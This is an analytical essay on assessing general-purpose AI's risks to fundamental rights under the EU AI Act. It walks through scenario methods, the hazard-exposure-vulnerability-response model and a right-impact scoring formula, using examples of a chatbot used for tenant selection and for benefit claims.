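# Scenario-based risk assessment for general-purpose AI and unpredictable effects on rights

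## General-purpose AI and the idea of risk to rights

General-purpose AI (GPAI) is AI that can perform many different tasks and that people put to uses its developer did not plan. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a wedding speech, summarise a medical file, write software and rank job applicants. Scenario-based risk assessment is a way to judge how such a model could affect people's rights. The assessor describes concrete situations in which somebody uses the model, rates how likely and how serious the harm in each would be, and decides which situations are acceptable. Engineers used this method on industrial plants long before lawyers took an interest in it. Lawyers did so largely because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose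 model has no specific purpose.

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models and systems separately. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, is a product that runs on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The legislators separated the two for legal certainty, as they explain in Recital 97. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system and places it on the market, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. People who use AI in their private lives are not deployers, so much chatbot use involves no deployer.

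Suppose a letting agent has forty applications for one flat. She pastes the applicants' letters into an ordinary chatbot and tells it to pick the best five. The company behind the chatbot is the provider and she is the deployer. The company did not plan for this use or rule it out.

### Interferences and violations

The rights at stake are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. It affects private companies mostly through legislation that puts its rights into practice, such as data-protection law or the EU directive against racial discrimination, which extends to housing.

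Lawyers call any limitation of a right an interference. It becomes a violation only if it cannot be justified. To be justified under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limitation must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve the general interest or protect the rights of others, and go no further than that aim requires. Limitations of a few rights, such as freedom from torture, can never be justified.

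In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In the preamble to the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026), the legislators accept that these bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They reason that the bans protect dignity, privacy and the rights of children, and that their scope is limited. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and providers whose systems have some other purpose need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. The legislators conclude that the interference is proportionate and therefore does not violate either freedom.

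The letting agent also interferes with her applicants' right to data protection when she pastes in their letters. She may be able to justify this, since she has to choose somebody and forty letters take a long time to read. If the chatbot moves applicants with foreign surnames down the list, she has no justification. In both cases, the argument depends on what she was trying to achieve. This is the underlying problem with general-purpose AI, and it arises before anyone has estimated a probability. An interference can be justified only by the aim of a particular use, and a model on its own has no use yet.

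### How the AI Act sorts systems

Article 5 of the Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. Article 6 defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers AI that is a product already regulated by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a check by an outside body. The second covers 25 uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Certain deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use.

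Article 50 adds transparency duties. For example, providers must let people know when they are dealing with a machine and must mark synthetic images and text. Popular summaries present this as a third level, "limited risk". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves it out of its scheme because legal scholars dispute whether it is a distinct level. This is reasonable, since a high-risk system can also have transparency duties. The Act places almost no obligations on all other systems.

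Nearly all of this depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Purpose can move a system from one risk level to another. Gasiola and colleagues point to emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but permits for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the employee is the same in both cases. They read the whole Act as a weighing of possible harm against the purpose that a provider or deployer pursues.

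Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The wording comes from product safety, where engineers can count failures and injuries. Harm to a right is harder to fit into this definition, and some legal scholars regard measuring rights as a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, but they observe that neither the original impact assessment for the Act nor the Commission's later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk.

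The legislators wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with its own concept of *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Because the definition includes "actual" effects, an effect that nobody foresaw can still count once it has happened. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the detail on how to do so is in a voluntary code of practice.

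### A model without a purpose

The separate chapter covers models, but the systems built on them must still be classified by purpose, which suits them poorly. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published for consultation in May, propose that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose would then include those uses. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

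The draft is not binding, but it closes a loophole that would let providers avoid the rules by not naming a purpose. It also makes classification nearly all-or-nothing. A provider must either exclude every listed use, clearly and in every document, or accept high-risk duties for a product that people mostly use for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and writing emails.

Suppose the provider excludes high-risk uses, but a small firm uses the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access. Under the Omnibus's rewording of the article, however, it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn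 its system into a high-risk one. The firm would then have to assess the model alone, although it knows less about it than the original provider does.

None of this applies to the letting agent, because Annex III has no entry for choosing tenants. An entry on creditworthiness might apply if she asked who can afford the rent, but it probably doesn't cover a request for "the best five". Yet she is doing almost the same thing to her applicants as the recruiter does to his, and hers could miss out on a home.

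*Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (Cabral, 2025) examines gaps of this kind. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by a fast procedure, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Housing might fit under essential services. Adding a new area requires new legislation, which is slow and may reopen the whole Act to negotiation. Cabral would replace the list with a test in which each provider assesses its system's risk to rights, and the result decides whether the system is high-risk. Uses now on the list would still be presumed high-risk, so that nobody loses protection.

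The list can also be too broad. A program that only finds duplicate job applications falls within a listed area, so its provider must document why it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

Cabral's strongest evidence is general-purpose AI itself. Legislators had not provided for it when they began drafting, and they invented a new category during the negotiations. His remedy is less convincing for the same technology. He argues that businesses understand the risks of their systems earlier and better than a legislator can. This is plausible for a company that makes software for schools, but the provider of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will do, so it has nothing definite to test. If providers and deployers choose how to measure risk, they can also choose a measure that puts their system in a lower class, which Gasiola and colleagues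 call "risk hacking". Cabral's reply to worries about self-assessment is that the presumption, together with enforcement, would restrain providers. But the presumption does not cover uses missing from the list, which his test is meant to catch.

A provider breaks the new bans in the Omnibus if generating the forbidden material is the system's purpose, or if the system's design, training or capabilities make it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. An image generator can therefore fall under the bans whatever purpose it is sold for. Legislators could write this rule because "nudification" apps had already spread and they knew exactly which harm they wanted to prevent, so the same approach cannot cover harms that nobody has yet described.

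### The law in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the dates for high-risk systems because, according to the legislators, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the date for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (original list) | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
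| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
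| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The FRIA is in the postponed part of the Act, so no deployer has to carry one out before December 2027. For now, the Act's sorting of systems by purpose has mostly not taken effect, and the rules in force on assessing risk to rights are those for the most capable general-purpose models.

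The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is hard to tell how much this matters. Cabral expects significant changes to be common, which would make the exemption temporary for many systems.

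### Three kinds of unpredictability

People often call general-purpose AI "unpredictable" without distinguishing three rather different problems.

One is *unforeseen use*. Nobody at the chatbot company expected the system to be used for tenant selection. Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not accord with the intended purpose. When a provider offers a system for almost any purpose, few uses meet that definition, so the concept rarely applies.

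A known use can also have an *unforeseen effect*. Suppose the company learns about letting agents and removes names and nationalities from the letters before the model processes them. The model might still score fluent, confident prose more highly, and so mark down people who write in their second language. Someone would have to test the known use or check who got the flats to discover this, because thinking up more uses would not reveal it.

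There are also *cumulative effects*, which appear only when many small ones add up. An applicant whom one letting agent turns down for clumsy prose can try the next agency, but if every agency in town relies on the same model, they will all judge her the same way. Each refusal may do little harm, and each agent could defend their own. The definition of systemic risk refers to spread along the value chain, which seems to fit this case, but it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The same prejudice in an older, cheaper model would probably not qualify, even if every letting agency used it.

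### What can happen, how likely is it, how bad would it be?

The definition in Article 3(2) has two parts, probability and severity, and takes for granted that the assessor already knows which harm to rate. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the engineers Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick put another question in front. To analyse a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, with a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. The risk is the complete list:

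*R* = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

They kept the list as a list. Multiplying probability by consequence would make a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance.

The letting agent's list might begin with three harms. The chatbot could rank applicants lower because of their surnames; she could get some idea of how likely that is by changing the surname on a letter and running it again. The chatbot could misread a letter and report rent arrears that do not exist. A thief could steal the letters the company stores, with their details of income and family. Each harm affects different people and involves different rights. A description of her using a chatbot to shortlist tenants, before anyone has rated a harm, is a *deployment scenario*. It becomes a *risk scenario* when the assessor adds a specific harm to specific people. Some legal scholars break each risk scenario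 down into four determinants (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response), a scheme they adapted from climate science.

A scenario also includes a user with an aim, which the model alone lacks, so a lawyer can work out whether an interference with a right is justified. Cumulative effects are still hard to assess, because each scenario describes one situation and the harm comes from many situations combined. An assessor can write a scenario about a whole town's rental market, but only after suspecting that the combined effect matters.

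Kaplan and Garrick expected critics to call any such list incomplete. They proposed adding an entry, number *N* + 1, with its own probability, to cover all the scenarios the analyst has not thought of. Analysts have some hope of keeping that probability small for a power station, because the design is fixed and engineers have years of operating records, but for a general-purpose model it could well be the largest on the list.

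## Building a risk scenario from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Kaplan and Garrick's three questions don't specify how to describe a scenario. An entry such as "the chatbot discriminates against an applicant" is hard to rate because it leaves out who the applicant is, what caused the discrimination and who could have stopped it. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) offer a way to break such an entry into parts, adapted from climate change research. They object that the AI Act assigns risk levels to broad areas of application and overlooks how a system's faults, the circumstances of the people it affects and existing safeguards interact. As a result, they argue, its rules can be too strict for one use and too lenient for another.

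### The model from climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, explains climate risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Climate-ADAPT, the EU's climate adaptation platform, uses drought as an example. Hazard is how often droughts occur and how intense they are. Exposure is the farmland they reach, and vulnerability depends on whether the crops resist drought and the fields have irrigation.

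*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) gives the panel's authors guidance on how to use these terms. An author who has shown only that floods will become more frequent should not write of "flood risk", because risk concerns the consequences for people or ecosystems. Authors need not quantify those consequences or their likelihood, as long as they indicate the degree of uncertainty. This makes the model easier to apply to rights, for which there are few measurements. Under the guidance, a bad consequence that is certain is a trade-off, not a risk.

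*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth determinant of risk, the *response*, which is what people do or fail to do about a danger. It also divided each determinant into *drivers*, such as income within vulnerability. A response can itself create risk. For example, when climate change reduces catches in the open Caribbean, small-scale fishers tend to move to shallow water and use methods that damage coral. Reefs reduce wave energy by 97% on average, so the coast behind a damaged reef has less protection from hurricanes.

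Simpson and colleagues distinguish three levels of complexity, using the European heatwave of 2018 as an example. At the simplest level, the assessor takes one driver for each determinant. For the railways, the hazard was extreme heat, the exposure was how long the tracks spent in it, and the vulnerability was how much heat the rails could tolerate. The response was to restrict shipping, the alternative to rail, because the rivers were too low. At the next level, several drivers interact, as when heat, drought and strong winds led to wildfires that killed more than 100 people in Attica, Greece. At the highest level, whole risks interact, such as those to food supplies, infrastructure and health. Novelli and colleagues argue that the AI Act considers only the simplest level.

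The IPCC slightly adapted this scheme for its Sixth Assessment Report, in which responses shape the other three determinants instead of being a fourth.

### The determinants of AI risk

Novelli and colleagues keep all four determinants and look for the drivers of each in AI.

| Determinant | What it covers | Examples of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of possible harm | An opaque model, biased data, coding mistakes, poor supervision |
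| Exposure | The people, goods and rights that the hazard can reach | Health, privacy, equality, education, the environment |
| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easier to harm | Low income, little education, age, ill health, the lack of a supervisory body |
| Response | Existing measures against the harm | Data-protection law, rules on data quality, human oversight |

Exposure changes the most in the move from climate to AI. An assessor can use a map to find the farmland a drought will reach, but needs legal judgement to decide which rights an AI system will reach. Novelli and colleagues find two ideas of vulnerability in the Act. The general one is that anyone who has rights can suffer harm to them. The specific one appears in the ban on AI that exploits people's age or disability, for example, and they consider its list of characteristics too short.

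Drivers can interact in three ways:

- They *aggregate* when they arise independently and add up. A system used on asylum seekers might damage both their right to asylum and their privacy.
- They *compound* when the combination has an effect of its own. Training data that represents a group poorly can do more damage in an overfitted model, meaning one that has learned its training examples too closely to cope with new ones.
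- They *cascade* when one sets off another. If nobody can see how a model works, its behaviour becomes hard to predict and then hard to manage. A system that blocks access to education can go on to damage equality and, in time, the legitimacy of democracy.

The authors find compounding most interesting in the case of vulnerability. A person's ethnicity, health, age and income can together put her in a position that none of these factors would explain alone.

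Each kind of interaction calls for a different remedy. A safeguard at the start of a cascade can prevent all the later steps. Where drivers compound, removing one may be enough, but drivers that aggregate have to be dealt with separately.

The four determinants overlap. Novelli and colleagues treat the lack of a supervisory body as a driver of vulnerability and governance measures as a response. An assessor who follows them could therefore count the same missing regulator twice, as a vulnerability and as an absent response, and overstate the risk.

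The model also includes risks from outside the AI system. *Extrinsic risks* have their own determinants but interact with the risk from AI. For example, if a hospital's AI misdiagnoses skin cancer because it is biased, outdated liability law may also make it hard for patients to find out who has to compensate them. *Ancillary risks* come from regulation. A ban on an AI system can discourage innovation, deprive people of the system's benefits and leave them with a replacement that is no safer.

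Counting these effects makes sense because a safeguard can do more harm than good, but it extends the assessment well beyond rights. Novelli and colleagues include risks to the AI market and to Europe's "digital sovereignty", so one scenario can include both an investor's losses and a defendant's extra years in prison.

### A tool that predicts reoffending

The authors work through one case in detail, an AI system that estimates for a criminal court how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

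The hazards of a tool that predicts reoffending include opacity, unreliability and training data that is outdated or incomplete. The tool may also lack validity, which means that it does not measure what it should. A tool trained on arrests, for example, might partly measure where the police patrol. These hazards can compound. Poor data may lead the tool to overestimate reoffending in some groups, and if the tool is also opaque, nobody notices. The same data is less dangerous if the tool's workings are open to inspection, because lawyers then have a better chance of finding the faulty data and having it corrected.

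Defendants are exposed, as are legal principles such as equality, the right to a defence and the rule that punishment requires personal guilt. The assessor must also consider the values the tool is meant to serve, including public safety, legal certainty and efficient trials. These can conflict in unexpected ways. For example, designers might try to make the tool fair by giving it only impersonal, unbiased data. It would then miss a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation, which a court should consider in order to judge him as an individual.

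Vulnerability depends on the defendants' ethnicity, education and economic situation. Novelli and colleagues also include the poor data literacy of judges and lawyers, which may lead them to rely too much on a score or misread it. Vulnerability also compounds with hazard, because a biased tool does more harm where discrimination is already common.

The responses are existing measures, such as data standards, bias checks and human oversight. A regulation might also bar the tool from using postcodes, which help to predict reoffending but are closely linked to ethnicity and social background.

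Unclear liability is one of the extrinsic risks. If a wrong prediction keeps someone in prison, that person may sue the developer or the court, and the prospect of such lawsuits may deter investors. An ancillary risk is that a complete ban would deprive society of whatever benefits the tool has.

The assessor uses these drivers to derive likelihood and severity, the two quantities in the Act's definition of risk. Likelihood depends on the hazards (how often the tool is likely to go wrong) and the responses (what is in place to prevent it). Severity depends on the hazards, the exposure and the vulnerability. Novelli and colleagues then use a matrix of likelihood and severity to assign a risk category, and check it with Robert Alexy's weight formula.

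This division is too simple, even for their own example. A judge who does not understand the score is more likely to follow a wrong one, so vulnerability also affects likelihood. A quick appeal may free a defendant after a month instead of a year, so a response can also reduce severity. The IPCC's version avoids this problem because it allows responses to change any of the other determinants. An assessor could follow it and count both vulnerability and response towards both likelihood and severity, but would then find it harder to avoid counting a driver twice.

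Novelli and colleagues placed their example in the highest risk category because they worked from a draft of the Act that prohibited such tools. The final ban is narrower. It covers predictions of crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of someone's personality, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red lines under the EU AI Act*. Annex III of the Act lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending as high-risk if they do not rely solely on profiling. Two tools with the same purpose can therefore fall into different categories depending on how they reach their predictions, which is roughly the approach Novelli and colleagues recommend for the whole Act.

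### An illustration: the benefits office

The following invented scenario applies the model to a general-purpose system. An officer in a town's benefits office decides claims for sickness benefit. A typical claim has thirty pages of forms, letters and medical reports. Nobody has asked her to use AI, but she has a backlog, so she pastes each claim into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a half-page summary. One claimant, writing in her second language, explains that she can walk to the shops on a good day. Her doctor notes that she has about one good day a week. The summary shortens this to "can walk to the shops", and the officer refuses the claim.

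The two hazards are that the chatbot tends to drop qualifications when it shortens a text and that the officer reads only the summary. They compound each other, because the missing qualifications would do no harm if she checked the file, and reading only the summary would do little harm if it were accurate.

The claimant is exposed, as are her entitlement to social security and her rights to non-discrimination and an effective remedy. But every time the officer pastes in a document, she interferes with the claimant's right to data protection, as the letting agent does. In the climate guidance's terms, this is therefore a trade-off rather than a risk, and there is no probability to estimate.

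Recital 58 of the Act describes people who apply for public benefits as "typically dependent on those benefits and services and in a vulnerable position". This claimant is also ill and less fluent than the officials she deals with, which makes it harder for her to explain what went wrong.

The claimant can appeal, which is the most important response. But if the officer saves the summary at the front of the file, the appeal panel may read it first and start from the same mistake, and the claimant may fall behind with her rent while she waits for a decision. Keeping the summaries out of the file is an easy remedy once an assessor has noticed this cascade.

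The office could also ban chatbots, but its staff might then use them on their own phones, where managers cannot check. Like the Caribbean fishers, they would create a new problem by responding to an existing one. If the ban worked, the backlog would grow and claimants would wait longer for their money, which is an ancillary risk. The office also faces an extrinsic risk if the law does not make clear whether it or the chatbot's provider is liable for the mistake.

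Annex III of the Act lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. In its examples for this entry, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats a tool for summarising medical reports as exempt from the high-risk rules, provided that it only summarises and that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The page treats a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's claim as high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. The scenario adds to the Act's approach by accounting for an officer with a general-purpose chatbot, who can switch from one use to the other in a minute.

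The exemption for summaries also assumes that the officer reads the reports, which she does not do in this scenario. An assessor who looked only at the tool's intended purpose would miss this, but if required to list the responses, the assessor would at least ask whether the officer checks the file. The Commission's examples also concern systems intended for benefits work, while nobody intended this tool for that purpose and the office may not know that the officer uses it.

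### Are scenarios the only way?

Novelli and colleagues believe that their model is particularly useful for general-purpose AI. They reason that if the purposes of such a system are unforeseeable, so are the values it will affect. They conclude that scenarios "seem the only way" to avoid treating all general-purpose AI the same when categorising and regulating it.

This goes too far, because the Act's chapter on models and its new ban on non-consensual intimate images already distinguish between general-purpose systems without relying on their purpose. But neither identifies who could suffer other kinds of harm or which rights are involved. A more modest claim would be that a regulator needs something like a scenario to identify them.

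The authors' own premise creates a problem even for the modest claim. If nobody can foresee which rights a general-purpose model will affect, nobody can fill in the exposure part of a scenario either. This is easy to miss because their worked example has a fixed purpose. Once the reader knows that the tool predicts reoffending for a court, it is fairly obvious that defendants are exposed, that judges may misread the score and that postcodes are a problem. The benefits scenario also begins with a known use. To write it before release, the chatbot's provider would first have had to think of an officer who summarises claims without permission.

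An assessor can list drivers of risk and reuse them even if nobody can list the uses. A chatbot that leaves qualifications out of benefit claims will probably also leave them out of tenancy applications, court papers and medical notes. Poverty, illness and a lack of fluency in the official language make people vulnerable in many settings, and officials already knew this before chatbots. Responses such as data-protection law and rights of appeal also already exist. When a new use is discovered, the assessor would only need to add the exposed rights and work out how the drivers interact. Similarly, Novelli and colleagues propose that the Commission publish the main drivers for each area in the Act.

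I think of this reply as largely right about vulnerability and response, but it is weaker for hazards.

Reisinger and colleagues point out that calling something a hazard already assumes that it could have bad consequences. Climate scientists who study only the physical changes therefore use a neutral term, "climatic impact-driver". Similarly, the habit of dropping qualifications is harmless, even welcome, in a summary of a film review, and becomes a hazard only when somebody's income depends on the missing words. A list drawn up before anyone knows how a model will be used would record tendencies like this one, and somebody would still have to work out where each is dangerous.

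Interactions between drivers are even harder to list in advance than the drivers themselves. Ten hazards and ten kinds of vulnerability already make a hundred pairs, and an assessor cannot tell which pairs compound without knowing something about the setting. A prepared list of drivers therefore helps assessors write a scenario for a known use faster, but they cannot use it to identify new uses. To cover unreported uses, they would have to extend the model from single uses to families of similar ones.

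### Three applications and their costs

Novelli and colleagues propose three ways to use their model under the Act. The most ambitious is to apply the Act's risk categories to scenarios, so that the same system could be prohibited in one situation and classed as minimal-risk in another. The Commission would set the main drivers, and national authorities would write the scenarios and assess particular cases. This was the main proposal in their 2023 preprint, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2024 they considered it the least practicable of the three, because the Act is modelled on product-safety law and the legislators had nearly finished it. They also expected critics to object that authorities in different countries would reach different results. They reply that a good assessment must consider context, and that the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice would supervise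 the authorities.

A detailed risk scenario can also help challenge a high-risk classification. Some drafts of the AI Act would have let a deployer argue that its system posed no significant risk, given the severity, intensity, likelihood and duration of the harm and the people it could affect. A scenario would be good evidence for that argument. The final Act leaves less room for it. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the exemption for systems without significant risk applies only under set conditions. A provider whose system meets none of these conditions cannot use a scenario to claim the exemption.

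The most promising application is risk management inside companies. Article 9 of the Act requires a system for identifying known and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and for updating the assessment with data collected after release. Novelli and colleagues assign this duty to deployers, although in the final Act it falls on providers. Their model would give providers a common vocabulary and a list of things to check while most of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems are still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

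Novelli and colleagues concede that detailed scenarios could complicate the Act's procedures and, in the short run, deter companies from investing in AI or using it. Rules that depend on so many factors may also give companies too little guidance, whereas a list of areas is crude but easy to follow. To limit the burden, Novelli and colleagues suggest that the EU specify the main drivers for each area, that companies automate part of the work, and that a few deployers with less risky systems try the method first.

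They expect the savings to outweigh these costs in the long run, because fewer harmless systems would face strict rules, but they give no figures to support this. This expectation is plausible for a tool with one purpose, such as predicting reoffending, because its provider can write a set of scenarios and keep them up to date. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and each may need a new scenario, so its provider could face the short-run costs repeatedly.

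## Assessing one model across many possible uses

The provider of a general-purpose model cannot write a scenario for every new use, but it could group similar uses and assess each group. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) set out a method for this in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They still estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm from the four determinants that Novelli and colleagues took from climate research. Their own method covers the next step, in which the assessor decides whether a use that harms one right benefits other rights enough to justify the harm.

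### From a general purpose to single uses

Their example is a language model that generates legal texts. The assessor first divides this general purpose into families of deployment scenarios, such as judicial decision-making and drafting legislation, and then divides each family into single scenarios. In judicial decision-making, a court might use the model to summarise documents, find earlier cases or predict how a case will end.

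The assessor makes five entries for each scenario. Ferrigno and colleagues illustrate them with a simpler system that books hospital appointments.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Features of the scenario | The patient's name, illness and request |
| Legal obligations | The deployer must ask for consent to process the patient's data |
| Affected rights | Privacy, health, non-discrimination |
| Rights that the use promotes or demotes | A system without encryption demotes privacy |
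| Order of priority | Health comes before data protection if a life is in danger |

Obligations and rights have separate entries because a deployer can meet its obligations and still harm somebody's rights. The benefits officer could follow every rule on consent and security, and the claimant would still lose her money because the summary left out "on a good day".

Small differences in a use's features can change which rights it affects. In another of the chapter's examples, a university uses AI to help award scholarships. If students consent and the university stores little data, the use promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. Without consent, it demotes privacy, even if the system is transparent. In that case, it also promotes social assistance if the only criterion is low income, or merit if the only criterion is academic performance. The example is rough, since consent is only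 one of the grounds on which EU law allows the use of personal data, and merit is not a right in the Charter. But an assessor who recorded only "AI for scholarships" would miss these differences.

Grouping uses into families helps with some unforeseen uses. Suppose a judge asks the model to translate a witness statement, a use nobody had listed. An assessor who has already worked on judicial decision-making knows that the right to a fair trial is at stake and knows which procedural rules apply, so they only have to work out what effects a mistranslation would have.

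A use outside every family gets no such help. Ferrigno and colleagues argue that the scenarios of the most capable general-purpose models include all those of high-risk systems. This makes the 25 uses in Annex III a natural place to start, but tenant selection is not among them. A model for legal texts is also much narrower than an ordinary chatbot, whose families would have to include housing, medicine, schoolwork and friendship. The chapter defines each family as exactly the scenarios listed in it, so a family cannot include Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for whatever the analyst has missed.

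### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

In *defeasible reasoning*, unlike in classical logic, new facts can overturn a conclusion that followed from the original premises. Ferrigno and colleagues treat each right as a rule that holds by default and call the conditions that override it *defeaters*.

They apply this to a state agency that wants to use facial recognition in public places. By default, people have a right not to be watched. If the system clearly improves public safety and nothing less intrusive would work, the agency may be justified in limiting that right. If evidence then emerges that the system targets minorities, the justification fails, although safeguards such as bias audits and human oversight might restore it.

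The chapter proposes deciding which consideration prevails by *definitional balancing*, which means resolving a conflict between rights with a rule that also covers later cases. A court that balanced case by case would decide only whether one letting agent was allowed to paste forty letters into a chatbot. With definitional balancing, it might add that agents may use a chatbot to summarise applications if they remove the names first and read the letters themselves before choosing, so the next agent would know the rule in advance. To find such a rule, the court would apply the proportionality test, asking whether a limit on a right serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and does more good than harm.

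The combination suits general-purpose AI because nobody can assess every use separately. A rule for one scenario also applies to others with the same features, but an unusual feature can still change the answer. In the chapter, Ferrigno and colleagues suggest an assumption that works against this, which they call reasonable but not necessary. If a general scenario demotes a right, no more detailed version of that scenario may promote it. An assessor would do better without this assumption, because it rules out finding a safeguard that turns a harmful use into a beneficial one.

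The order of priority works as a list of fallbacks. In the chapter's example, a provider wants to stop a lethal pandemic and trains an AI system on patients' records without their consent. Privacy is first on the list and public health second. The use demotes privacy, so the assessor moves down the list and adopts public health. This step doesn't test whether the provider needed to use the records without consent, so the assessor has to settle that beforehand.

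### The degree of right impact

Ferrigno and colleagues then turn these lists into a score, the *degree of right impact*. A right in place *x* on a list of *y* rights has the weight *y*/*x*. The score of a scenario is:

degree = (sum of *y*/*x* for the rights upheld) − (sum of *y*/*x* for the rights demoted)

The assessor adds up the scores of all the scenarios in each family, then adds the family totals together. A higher total is better. By the chapter's definition, a model's legal risk is minimal if its provider designs it for a selection of uses that scores at least as high as any other selection.

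Suppose a court uses the model for legal texts to predict judgments. The assessor ranks the right to a fair trial first, non-discrimination second and data protection third, so their weights are 3, 1.5 and 1. Judges start to follow the predictions without thinking, which demotes the right to a fair trial, while the other two rights are upheld. The score is (1.5 + 1) − 3 = −0.5. The sums are unrounded, as in the first version of the formula, which Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo published in *Automating Business Process Compliance for the EU AI Act* (2023). Rounding both up to whole numbers would give a score of 0.

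### Testing the score

Now suppose that the assessor adds freedom of expression at the bottom of the list. The predictions do not affect it, but a right counts as upheld as long as the use does not demote it and it does not conflict with a higher right that the use upholds. The weights become 4, 2, 1.33 and 1, and the score rises to +0.33, although nothing has changed for the people on trial. The same happens on any longer list:

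| Rights on the list | Weight of the first | Weight of all the others | Score if the use demotes only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.33 | +0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.42 | +1.42 |

Listing more rights therefore improves the score for the same harm, whether the assessor is being thorough or padding the list. The 2023 version is better in this respect because it counts only values that a use actively promotes. The length of the list also distorts comparisons between uses. Demoting the first of five rights subtracts 5 points, while demoting the only right on a list subtracts 1, even if it is the right to life.

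Adding up scenarios can also hide a harm in one behind a benefit in another. Suppose lawyers also use the model to find earlier cases, and the only right listed for that use is the right to an effective remedy, which the use upholds. This scenario scores 1, so the two together score +0.5, and the total no longer shows that anyone has lost a fair trial. In law, the benefit to the lawyers would not excuse the harm to the defendants, because the aim of one use cannot justify an interference that another use causes.

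With a single-purpose system, the provider would at least discover the problem when it looked for the best selection of uses, because dropping the predictions would raise the total from 0.5 to 1. For general-purpose models, however, Ferrigno and colleagues define the selection by whole families. Judicial decision-making would stay in because its total is positive, and the predictions would stay in with it.

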